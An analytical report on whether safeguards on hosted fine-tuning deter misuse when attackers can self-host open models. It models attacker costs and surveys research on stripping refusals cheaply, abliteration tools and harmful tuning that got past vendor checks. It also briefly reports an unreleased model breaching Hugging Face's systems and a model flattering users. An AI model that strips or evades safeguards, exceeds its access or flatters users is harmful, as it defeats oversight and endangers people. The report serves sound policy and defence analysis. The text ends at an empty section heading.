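# Do safeguards on hosted fine-tuning deter misuse when attackers can run open models themselves?

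## Hosted fine-tuning, self-hosting and the two claims

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Businesses use it to make a general model sort documents their way, keep to a house format or cope with a language it handles badly. Several companies sell hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads the examples, the company trains a private version of the model on its own servers, and the customer sends requests to that version over the internet. Because the same service could help someone who wants a model to write malware or run a fraud, hosts check customers, screen the uploaded data, test the tuned model and watch how people use it. Critics doubt that these safeguards achieve much, because an attacker can download another model for free and train it on rented machines with nobody watching.

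### Weights and trained refusals

A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to a user's input. The developer sets these weights by training the model, first on an enormous body of text. The model learns most of what it knows in this stage, including some chemistry and programming that the developer would rather not share with everyone. In a much shorter second stage, the developer trains the model on examples of good conduct, including refusals of harmful requests. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

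Fine-tuning changes those weights again. The training program compares the model's answer to each example with the answer the customer wants and shifts the weights slightly to narrow the difference. The ordinary procedure does not protect the weights that produce refusals. The model's underlying knowledge is much harder to change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first stage of training and that developers struggle to remove it afterwards. A little extra training can therefore damage the refusals and leave the knowledge intact.

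Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes an experiment that showed how little tuning it takes to weaken a model's refusals. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, and Meta's Llama-2-Chat, whose weights are public. Ten harmful examples made both models answer most of the harmful requests the team tried, and the job at OpenAI cost less than $0.20. The tuned models also complied with kinds of request that were not among the ten examples. The team concluded that the tuning had added no new behaviour and had mostly uncovered what was already there. Popular datasets with nothing harmful in them also weakened the refusals, though less. The results are good evidence of how easily tuning can undo refusals, but they say little about how well a host's current checks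 work, because they are nearly three years old and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

Newer tests on other models show smaller effects in the same direction. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tuned open models of 8 to 14 billion weights on ordinary tasks, mixing in varying shares of harmful examples. In one test with 1,000 training examples and no special protection, the tuned model gave unsafe answers to 15.1% of malicious instructions when none of the examples were harmful, and to 27.6% when a tenth were.

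### Two kinds of host

Some hosts fine-tune models that are available nowhere else, and others fine-tune models that anyone can download. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts models into seven levels of access, from those no outsider can use to those whose weights, data and code are all public. Fine-tuning through a company's interface is the fourth level. From the fifth level up, anyone can download the weights, and the developer loses control of what people do with them.

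On the fourth rung, a closed vendor offers tuning of its own model but never releases the weights, whether original or tuned. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all sold tuning on these terms, but mostly not of their best models. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the large developers and found that Anthropic offered only Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's cloud. Google was the exception, since customers could tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists three models, all from the GPT-4.1 family of April 2025, although Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as their example of a model that customers can tune. An attacker turned away by a closed vendor has therefore often lost access to a good older model, and that is the model to compare with what he could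 run himself.

OpenAI is also phasing out hosted fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July it stopped accepting them from those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027, though their existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI gives no reason in its notice. A newcomer who intends misuse can no longer start tuning there, and OpenAI's checks on tuned models now apply only to existing customers.

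An open-weight host tunes or serves models whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Thinking Machines Lab runs one such service, called Tinker. Under the company's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), customers upload their own data, tune models from several developers and may download the tuned weights of certain open ones. In July 2026 the company released its first model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company posted the full weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and also made Inkling available for tuning on Tinker. A customer whom Tinker refuses can therefore download the same model from Hugging Face. Some companies host both kinds of model. Microsoft tunes OpenAI's closed models and several open ones on its Foundry platform.

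A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but not one that others run themselves. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month and which the company could not recall.

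### Where a host can step in

A host can first screen for misuse when a customer opens an account. Identity checks can keep out people the host has already banned and deter those unwilling to give a name and payment card, but a first-time offender with genuine identity documents will pass. When Tinker opened in October 2025, Thinking Machines kept a waiting list and approved users over time. BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* presented this vetting as a way to help prevent abuse.

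Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check of the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training begins. If the check finds such content above a set severity, the job fails, the customer receives a message naming the categories, and Microsoft charges nothing. This catches openly harmful examples, whether an attacker or a careless business uploaded them. But the Stanford brief reports that fine-tuning on data that moderation tools had passed as clean also weakened refusals, and it concludes that screening the data is not enough by itself.

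For that reason, hosts also test the finished model. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, from harassment to instructions for illegal acts, and blocks deployment if the model falls below the pass mark for any category. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. These tests can catch a model that no longer refuses harmful requests even if its training data looked harmless, including when a customer caused the change by accident. They cover only the harms on the host's list, and a model can fail some questions and still be deployed as long as its failure rate is low enough.

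Monitoring is the host's last opportunity to catch misuse, and the only one based on what people do with the model. Microsoft screens requests and answers in real time on some of its hosted models, if content filtering is switched on. Monitoring can catch a customer who behaved well until the tests were over, or who turns to misuse months later, and the host can then close the account. Hosts largely decide for themselves how closely to monitor. Thinking Machines reserves the right "(but not the obligation)" to monitor its customers' use, and may suspend them at once for breaking its rules.

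Hosts can also change the training itself. Liu and colleagues sort such defences by when they act. Some harden the model before the customer's data arrives, some restrain what it can learn during tuning, and some repair it afterwards. Their method works during tuning. On average, it left the share of unsafe answers 5 to 12 percentage points lower than six rival defences did, whose performance they call "far from satisfactory".

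A closed vendor keeps all of these controls for as long as the model exists, but an open-weight host can no longer monitor use once a customer downloads the tuned weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) still binds that customer, as it binds anyone who downloads the company's models. But enforcing it depends on somebody noticing a breach, and the company can't see what the customer does on its own machines.

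### The attacker's four routes

Somebody who wants a capable model without refusals can get one in four ways.

1. He can tune one through a host, closed or open-weight. The host supplies the machines and most of the engineering, and he has to get past its safeguards.
2. He can tune and run an open-weight model himself, which is self-hosting. The weights cost nothing, but he needs hardware of his own or rented graphics processors, which cloud companies price by the GPU-hour (one processor for one hour), and he needs to know what he is doing. For a small model the bill is modest; the largest open models are another matter.
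3. He can download a stripped model, an open-weight model that somebody else has already altered so that it no longer refuses. Casper and colleagues speak of thousands of such text models. He skips the tuning and still has to run the thing.
4. He can use a hosted service that sells unrestricted output. The operator has dealt with both the model and the hardware, and he needs only an account and perhaps a subscription.

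Safeguards on hosted fine-tuning affect only people who use the hosted service. They were never meant to cover other routes, and no equivalent exists for self-hosting. A developer can publish an open-weight model with filters that block harmful requests, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone who holds the model can trivially switch them off. Refusals trained into the model can also be removed. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough tuning on enough data, so a developer can at most hope to make the work "sufficiently onerous".

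### The two claims

The critics claim that safeguards on hosted fine-tuning displace attackers. An attacker is displaced when a host blocks him and he switches to another route, such as his own GPUs or a model stripped of its safeguards, so the harm still happens. The argument is simplest for an open-weight host. If Tinker refuses to tune Inkling on an attacker's data, he can download Inkling and tune it elsewhere, spending some extra money and a few evenings. For a closed vendor, the critics must also assume that some open model is good enough for his purpose. How often that is true depends on the capability gap, which is how far the best model an attacker can self-host trails the best one offered only as a service.

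The critics' claim relies on a method that policy analysts already apply to open releases. Bengio and colleagues describe it as marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger from models and other technologies that exist anyway. By the same method, a safeguard's benefit is the harm it prevents minus whatever harm reappears by another route. Bengio and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk, each acceptable when judged alone, can add up to a large one. Similarly, several weak obstacles may together stop people whom none of them would have stopped alone.

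Defenders of safeguards on hosted fine-tuning claim that the safeguards deter many attackers. An attacker is deterred when he gives up because every route now takes more money or effort than the result is worth to him. Few people with a grudge or a fraudulent scheme have trained a model, and renting processors, preparing data and keeping a model running all take patience as well as money. A host does that work for its customers, so the attackers it turns away have to do it themselves. Bengio and colleagues give this view some support. They write that "many users will not have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards" from open-weight models, and that taking a model down from a public site is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. They don't estimate how many such users there are, and they add in the first passage that highly motivated attackers remain a concern.

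The two claims therefore conflict less than they first appear to, since a safeguard could deter a bored teenager but only push a criminal group to self-hosting. The two sides disagree about how many attackers there are of each kind and how much harm each kind would do. Neither claim settles whether a host should use safeguards. Liu and colleagues point out that in hosted fine-tuning the responsibility for safety falls entirely on the provider, which may face legal liability for what its tuned models produce. That is reason enough for a company to screen, even if everyone it turned away tuned an open model on a rented GPU instead.

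Displacement is the usual result only if most of the people whom hosts stop have an open model that serves their purpose, can afford and manage a way to make it comply, and are persistent enough to look for one. Safeguards deter misuse only if a sizeable group of people would have tuned a model through a host, are caught by the host's checks, and then find every remaining route too expensive or too much trouble. The difficulty of training a model is not enough to establish that last condition, because a model already stripped of its refusals needs no training, and an unrestricted service needs no hardware either. Defenders of the safeguards therefore have to show that even the easiest alternative puts people off.

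## When blocking one route deters an attacker

Whether an attacker gives up when a host blocks him depends on how much he wants the result and what his other routes would cost. In a simple decision model, success is worth v dollars to him, and each route has a quality q, between 0 and 1, for how well it serves his purpose, and a full cost c. The full cost includes money and the dollar equivalent of the hours he spends, the skills he has to learn and the risk of getting caught. A route is worth v × q − c to him. He picks the route worth the most, or does nothing if no route has a positive value.

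Safeguards on hosted fine-tuning make the hosted route harder and riskier for an attacker but leave the other routes unchanged. Identity checks make an attacker more likely to be caught, and data screening adds delays and failed attempts.

### Three cases with invented figures

The figures here are invented to show the arithmetic. Hosted tuning without safeguards costs an attacker $50 and works perfectly (q = 1), so every attacker who values success at more than $50 uses the host. The host then adds a safeguard that costs $2,000 to defeat, which raises the cost of the hosted route to $2,050.

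Suppose first that an attacker can tune the same model on rented machines for $500. Attackers who value success at between $50 and $500 give up, because every route now costs more than success is worth to them. Those who value it at more than $500 switch to self-hosting instead of defeating the safeguard. Any safeguard that costs more than $450 to defeat has the same effect, so raising that cost from $2,000 to $20,000 would deter nobody else.

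If self-hosting costs $5,000, as it might for a very large model, attackers willing to pay between $50 and $2,050 give up. Those willing to pay more still find it cheaper to defeat the safeguard than to self-host, so nobody switches. Every dollar added to the cost of defeating the safeguard makes a few more attackers give up, until that cost reaches $4,950. Beyond that, self-hosting is cheaper.

A closed vendor's customers face a different choice, because the model they could self-host may be worse. Suppose self-hosting costs $500 and gives an attacker only 60% of the value v he would get from the vendor's model. Self-hosting is then worth 0.6v − 500 to him, so attackers whose v is between $50 and about $833 give up. Defeating the safeguard is worth v − 2,050, which is more than self-hosting is worth only when v is above $3,875. Attackers between $833 and $3,875 therefore switch to the weaker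 model, and those above $3,875 defeat the safeguard. Doubling the cost of defeating it to $4,000 would make attackers between $3,875 and $8,875 switch to the weaker model too, but it would not make anyone else give up.

### Adding a free stripped model

A stripped model needs no tuning, so it can cost an attacker almost nothing. Suppose one is free and is 60% as useful to him as a model tuned by the host. Then anyone who wants the result still gains by using the stripped model, so the safeguard deters nobody.

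The safeguard still has some effect. Before the host added it, attackers who valued success at less than $125 already preferred the stripped model, since the better hosted result was not worth $50 to them. The safeguard raises that threshold to $5,125. Attackers between the two figures still go ahead, but with the stripped model, which serves them less well than the hosted one.

| Alternative to the host | Who gives up | Who switches | Who defeats the safeguard |
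|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, self-hosted for $500 | $50 to $500 | above $500 | nobody |
| Same model, self-hosted for $5,000 | $50 to $2,050 | nobody | above $2,050 |
| Weaker model (q = 0.6), self-hosted for $500 | $50 to $833 | $833 to $3,875 | above $3,875 |
| Free stripped model (q = 0.6) | nobody | $125 to $5,125 | above $5,125 |

Even this effect disappears if the free model is as good as the hosted one (q = 1), because attackers then had no reason to use the host. An open-weight host is close to this case when a good stripped copy of the model it tunes is already circulating. The exception is an attacker who needs the model trained on his own material. He would compare using the free stripped model with tuning the open model himself. If self-tuning costs $500 and fully meets his needs, he uses the stripped model when success is worth less than $1,250 to him and tunes his own when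 it is worth more.

An attacker gives up when the result is worth less to them (v) than cost divided by quality (c ÷ q) on every route. If c ÷ q is $50 for the unguarded hosted route, blocking that route deters no one when an alternative has a c ÷ q of $50 or less. A stripped model with a quality of 0.6 meets that threshold if running it costs $30. If running it costs $120, blocking the hosted route still deters attackers who value the result at between $50 and $200. A little trouble in finding and running a stripped model can therefore deter people who don't want the result very much.

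### How many attackers, and how much harm

The boundaries don't show how many attackers fall between them. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a host without safeguards, 900 of whom value success at $200 and 100 at $3,000, and the harm they do is proportional to those values. If they can self-host the same model for $500, the safeguard makes the 900 give up and prevents 37.5% of the harm. If the model they can self-host is only 60% as good, the same 900 give up, but the other 100 do less damage, so the safeguard prevents 62.5% of the harm. Defenders and critics of the safeguard could both be correct when one side cites the 900 who give up and the other cites the harm that remains. In reality, harm need not be proportional to what an attacker would pay. A man harassing a former partner might give up sooner than a professional fraudster even if he would have done more damage to his victim.

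Bengio and colleagues judge that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove refusals. Too little skill means a high c, too little incentive means a low v, and either leads a user to give up. Some of these users would still download a model whose refusals somebody else has removed.

Repeated misuse and cost sharing also affect which route is cheaper. A host can ban an account whenever it detects misuse, so an attacker may have to pay the $2,050 again after each ban, whereas most of the cost of tuning a model oneself comes only once. If self-hosting costs $5,000, an attacker who plans one campaign would rather defeat the safeguard, but one who plans three and expects a ban after each would pay $6,150 on the hosted route and does better to self-host. Groups can also split the cost of self-hosting. Twenty people who share a $500 tuning job pay $25 each, which is less than any of them would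 have paid the unguarded host, and if one of them publishes the result, everyone else can use the stripped model for free.

Switching can also reduce oversight, which the decision model leaves out. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to models without offering a supervised alternative moves activity from places where somebody can partly audit it to places with very little oversight. The same could happen with hosted fine-tuning, because a host that turns a customer away can no longer monitor him. If its monitoring would have caught him later, turning him away leaves him better off. Gomes's evidence comes mainly from chip smuggling under export controls and from employees using chatbots their employers forbid, so it supports the point about fine-tuning only by analogy. He also expects supervised alternatives to keep a larger share of activity in view, though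 not the activity of people who specifically want to avoid supervision.

### The attacker in defence research

Researchers who design defences against harmful fine-tuning mostly study an attacker who can only use a hosted service. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up. A user uploads a dataset that mixes ordinary examples with some harmful ones, on purpose or by accident. The host controls the whole training process and tries to keep the tuned model safe without making it worse at the user's legitimate task. The defence first trains the model so that harmful examples have little influence on its weights, then gives less weight to examples that look harmful while tuning on the customer's data. A defence does well in such a test if the tuned model answers few harmful requests, but the test doesn't cover what an attacker does after getting a model that won't help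 him.

A defence of this kind lowers q on the hosted route instead of raising c, which changes which attackers leave. Suppose it halves q to 0.5, while the hosted route still costs $50 and self-hosting the same model costs $500. Attackers who value a fully useful model at between $50 and $100 give up. Those who value it at between $100 and $900 stay with the host and accept a half-useful model, and those above $900 switch to self-hosting. An imperfect defence may therefore keep some attackers on the host whom a strict check would have sent to a better model elsewhere.

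The skill and computing power that a host supplies to an attacker come under c. Access to proprietary models, which Nguyen and colleagues list among the advantages of hosting, comes under q. The harder these are to replace, the more a host's safeguards can achieve.

Some researchers try to protect models that anyone can download, without relying on a host. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) freeze a small part of the model before release so that harmful examples cannot easily change the rest, while users can still train most of the weights. In six combinations of model and dataset, the rate of successful attacks stayed close to its pre-release level after tuning on harmful examples, although the protection reduced usefulness more noticeably on one harder dataset. Their attacker has about 100 harmful examples and a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. They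 do not consider attacks on the frozen part, which they regard as much more expensive than ordinary tuning, and they assume that the developer can protect it in practice.

Huang and colleagues concede that an attacker with far more resources than the one they describe could train or repurpose another model, which would make protecting the released one less relevant. The attacker they describe has little money compared with organised crime groups, and even hobbyists who pool their money could spend more.

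If a defence like this worked outside the laboratory, it would help hosts more than strengthening their own checks when self-hosting is cheap. Raising the cost of self-hosting from $500 to $1,500 would make attackers give up on any misuse worth less than $1,500 to them, up from $500, while adding to a $2,000 safeguard would change nothing. However, attackers can choose which model to download, so the protection would have to cover every open model that serves their purpose, including those already released.

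### Most possible attacks never pay

Computer security has an older version of this dispute. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft asked why most internet users come to no harm in a given year even though they choose weak passwords and ignore security advice. They argue that a criminal who attacks in bulk has to cover his costs across all his targets, most of whom yield nothing. Knowing the name of someone's dog might open the occasional bank account, but finding out the dogs' names for a million people costs far more than those accounts would bring in. An attack that is easy to demonstrate on one chosen victim can therefore still lose money at scale.

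In the decision model, Florêncio and Herley's argument means that v is low for most schemes, because v has to reflect an attacker's average gain. This supports the case for safeguards, because if most schemes are worth little, even $500 for self-hosting is too much for most would-be attackers. But safeguards shouldn't be credited with preventing schemes worth less than $50, which would not have happened on an unguarded host either.

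The argument applies to attackers who seek profit from many targets. It doesn't cover attackers who have no need to break even, such as a stalker with one victim in mind or a group that wants to kill as many people as possible. Language models may also weaken the argument for profit-seeking attackers. Bulk attacks are unprofitable partly because each target takes work, and a model can do much of that work for almost nothing by writing a convincing personal message to every target. If that makes a scheme profitable, the cost of preparing the model will not stop it, because $500 spread over a million targets is a twentieth of a cent each.

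### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that showing an open model can help someone do harm proves little without a comparison to what that person could already do with closed models or a search engine. The difference is the open model's marginal risk. Their six-step framework asks an analyst to name the threat, establish the risk that exists without open models, identify existing defences, gather evidence of what open models add, judge how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and state the remaining uncertainty. They found that the research on misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was not good enough to establish how large the marginal risk was.

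In the first worked case, where attackers can self-host the same model for $500, removing the host's safeguard would bring back attackers willing to pay between $50 and $500 and save $450 for each attacker willing to pay more. A company that considers these effects small may decide that its checks are not worth annoying legitimate customers.

The objection is that the baseline of existing risk moves when companies act on this reasoning. Suppose two closed vendors each have a safeguard that costs $2,000 to defeat, attackers have $50 in other costs, and no open model is good enough to replace the vendors' models. Attackers willing to spend less than $2,050 give up. If vendor A weakens its safeguard so that it costs $1,000 to defeat, attackers go to A, and the threshold falls to $1,050. Vendor B's stronger safeguard now deters nobody, so B can match A without bringing back any attackers. A further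 cut by A to $900 would bring back only attackers willing to spend between $950 and $1,050, and B matches that too. None of these $100 cuts looks large compared with the situation just before it, but after ten of them neither vendor has any safeguard left, and everyone willing to spend more than $50 is back.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) warn that companies' protections may erode gradually, which they call a "boiling frog" effect. Protections may also fall suddenly, when one company lowers its own and several others follow at once. They add that matching a rival may do harm even when the rival has already relaxed its protections. Some harms, such as those from bad health advice or help with suicide, grow with the number of people exposed, so a second lax company adds to them. Two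 models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

A developer can keep rivals' releases from raising the baseline by fixing it at a past date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles its most dangerous capabilities, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly describes one of its thresholds for novel weapons relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But as a fixed baseline ages, comparing a model with it becomes less useful for judging whether a particular safeguard still makes a difference,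 because a model can be far more useful than the tools of 2021 and no more useful than one that anybody can now download.

### Clauses that let developers relax

Developers that use a frozen baseline to decide when a model needs safeguards may still use a moving one to decide how strong those safeguards must be. Williams and colleagues report that thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025, and that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

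OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. Even if OpenAI never invokes the clause, the internal group that reviews its safeguards also considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments.

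If both vendors in the example had followed OpenAI's condition of staying more protective than the other developer, B could have lowered its safeguards only to just above $1,000, and A could not have used B as a reason to go lower. The rule stops the spiral only if every developer adopts it, because a developer without it can keep cutting its safeguards, and each cut would allow the others to lower theirs to just above its level.

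The clause also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most fraud and harassment fall outside that definition, so the clause doesn't justify relaxing checks for them on tuned models. The clause does apply to hosted fine-tuning of the most capable models. OpenAI lists enabling fine-tuning, along with releasing weights, among the changes that may require a new review of a model already in use. A tuned version of a model below the High level ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to think its capabilities have grown significantly.

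This wording may change. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described stricter requirements, including stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended.

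Anthropic has gone further in tying its commitments to its rivals' conduct. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. By May 2025, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and committed it to press for US regulation in that event. The third version, in force since February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to the industry recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them.

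Anthropic justifies this as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen. The person who led the rewriting argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic still plans to maintain some protections whatever its rivals do. For example, it intends to keep its automatic filters against known chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first ones it built.

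Other developers' clauses are looser. Google wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and it removed that line in September. The September edition still allowed Google to adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Google issued version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. Microsoft's framework is the most relevant to hosted tuning because it measures what a model adds to other available tools, including "currently available open-weights models".

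Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply such clauses reliably. A company would have to measure a rival's capabilities, although it struggles to measure its own, and then judge safeguards that the rival may keep secret. Both tasks are easier when the rival's model is open-weight, because anyone can test the model and its developer's safeguards matter less when users can remove them. A company could therefore justify relaxing its own safeguards most easily by pointing to an open-weight release. It would still have to show that doing so would not add much to the total risk, which requires knowing what self-hosting the open model costs an attacker and how well the model serves his purposes.

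## What it costs to strip or retrain small and mid-sized open models

Researchers and journalists have priced self-hosting for models that fit on one or a few graphics processors, which in practice means up to about 70 billion weights. Most of them measured the cost of removing refusals, which has fallen since 2023 from a couple of hundred dollars to less than a dollar of machine time. Teaching a model something it doesn't know usually costs more, and fewer people have measured that cost.

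### Prices in 2023

In 2023, a hosted fine-tuning job on GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples cost under $0.20, according to Stanford HAI. The team that ran it concluded that getting around a closed model's refusals was as easy and cheap as getting around an open model's.

Those twenty cents covered only the tuning. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) also counted labour, and estimated that removing GPT-4's refusals through OpenAI's service would cost under $245. About $180 of that went on preparing the examples, mostly on paying undergraduate research assistants to write harmful requests. The tuning came to about $63, an estimated price because OpenAI did not yet offer tuning of GPT-4. Tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2.10.

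In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned what had been the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. They used one graphics processor and spent less than $200, which covered renting the processor and generating examples by machine but not their own time. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and their version refused 5. Its scores on two general tests each rose by a point, from 62% to 63% and from 82% to 83%. The researchers did not release the tuned model, their data or the exact method.

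Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, report that hobbyists posted copies of the smallest Llama 2 model with its safeguards stripped on public code sites within two days of its release. They estimate that one stripped 70-billion-weight version, made by other developers, cost $200. Meta used about 1.7 million GPU-hours to train the original, which would cost an outsider $3 million to $6 million in GPU rental. An attacker who starts from open weights does not have to pay for that training.

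### From hours to minutes

According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing refusals from a model of a given quality took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The figures are rough because one was scaled up from a smaller model's training run and another came from private correspondence. Part of the drop came from better small models rather than better ways of removing refusals. By 2024 a model with 8 billion weights was as good as an earlier one with 65 billion, and a smaller model takes less time to alter.

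In May 2026 the Financial Times used a free program from a public code site to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took under ten minutes and no specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the FT's report. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. The program's creator told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

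The newspaper's test is suggestive but incomplete evidence about cost. The article doesn't say what machine the FT used, how many attempts it took or whether the altered model still performed well. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights, and Lermen and colleagues estimate that just holding a model that size takes at least 35 GB of graphics memory, even when it is heavily compressed. That is more than an ordinary laptop has. "Without specialist hardware" may therefore mean that the FT used an expensive desktop or a smaller derivative of the model.

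Developers could build resistance to stripping into the weights before release, but such protections have so far failed against simple attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found this, and *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open models, largely confirmed it. Newer models do not consistently resist better either. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent models with their predecessors and concluded that abliteration, which removes refusals by editing a model's weights, was "not uniformly" getting harder. Adam Hadley, who runs the campaign group Tech Against Terrorism, writes in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* that he knows of no major open release whose developer published the results of trying to strip the safeguards from its own model.

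Running the model afterwards costs far more than stripping it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, rents for $2.50 to $3 an hour. At that rate, ten minutes costs at most 50 cents, while eight hours a day for a month costs $600 to $720. An attacker who runs a small model on a decent computer of their own avoids both charges, but one who wants a 70-billion-weight model available all day has to pay the rent or share the machine.

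### Removing refusals, teaching a skill, raising capability

Fine-tuning for misuse covers at least three activities, which differ in what the attacker needs and in how much a host can do about them. Both sides of the debate talk about them as if they were one.

Removing refusals takes the fewest resources because the knowledge the model withholds is already in its weights. Ten examples were enough in 2023, and today's automated programs need none from the user.

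This is also the job that data screening and pre-deployment tests target most directly. Researchers have still got harmful tuning past vendors' checks, as Davies, Winsor and colleagues did with OpenAI's in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*. An attacker who only needs a small open model that doesn't refuse can avoid the checks altogether for under a dollar.

An attacker who wants to teach a model a specific harmful skill or style it lacks, such as imitating one person's writing or using specialist knowledge that the developer kept out of the training text, needs examples of that skill or style. The computing is cheap where good examples are public and success is easy to score. Rank and colleagues had AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code on their own, train very small open models (1.7 to 4 billion weights) on one skill at a time. Each run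 had ten hours on a single H100, which costs up to about $30. One agent brought Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89% on a test of issuing correct commands to other software, compared with 67% for the version that Google tuned itself.

Harmful skills rarely come with clean public examples and a way to score results automatically. Gopal and colleagues spent $20 tuning their stripped Llama 2 on virology papers and saw no appreciable gain in accuracy or ability. Restoring knowledge that a developer has deliberately filtered out costs more. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the best such filtering to date, which held up through 10,000 steps of hostile tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) in models of about 7 billion weights. It estimates that this tuning would cost about $200 in computing. That is one writer's estimate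 and leaves out the work of finding the text, and the underlying tests used stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

Hosted safeguards are probably most effective against this kind of custom tuning, because a ready-made stripped model can't substitute for it. A customer who is turned away has to do the tuning himself, which costs tens or hundreds of dollars plus the engineering work. The exception is training material that is harmful only in how it is used. If a fraudster wants messages that read like a particular bank's letters, a filter wouldn't flag the letters, so the host has to rely on identity checks and on monitoring how he uses the model.

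Companies raise a model's capability across a whole field with teams of specialists and, as Rank and colleagues note, thousands of GPU-hours per model. The best agent the researchers tested produced models that averaged 23.2% across seven tests, against 51.1% for the companies' own versions. Before the agents trained them, the models scored 18.1% with only a few worked examples in the prompt.

A narrower attempt did better. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used eight GPU-hours, costing under $36, to improve a 32-billion-weight open model at hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. Its success rate rose by more than 40% from a baseline of 58%. However, the baseline counted only one attempt at each puzzle, and the largest gain came from letting the model revise its instructions and try again, with no change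 to its weights. That helps an attacker who can keep retrying, for example on a copied file, but helps much less against a login page that locks him out. Retraining the model on 33 of its own successful attempts also helped, though this kind of retraining tends to use more computing.

Hosted safeguards do little to limit this third kind of work. Programming exercises contain nothing for screening to flag, and tests for harmful answers don't measure the tuned model's skill. The vendor limits such a customer only by choosing which models to offer for tuning.

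### Who did the work

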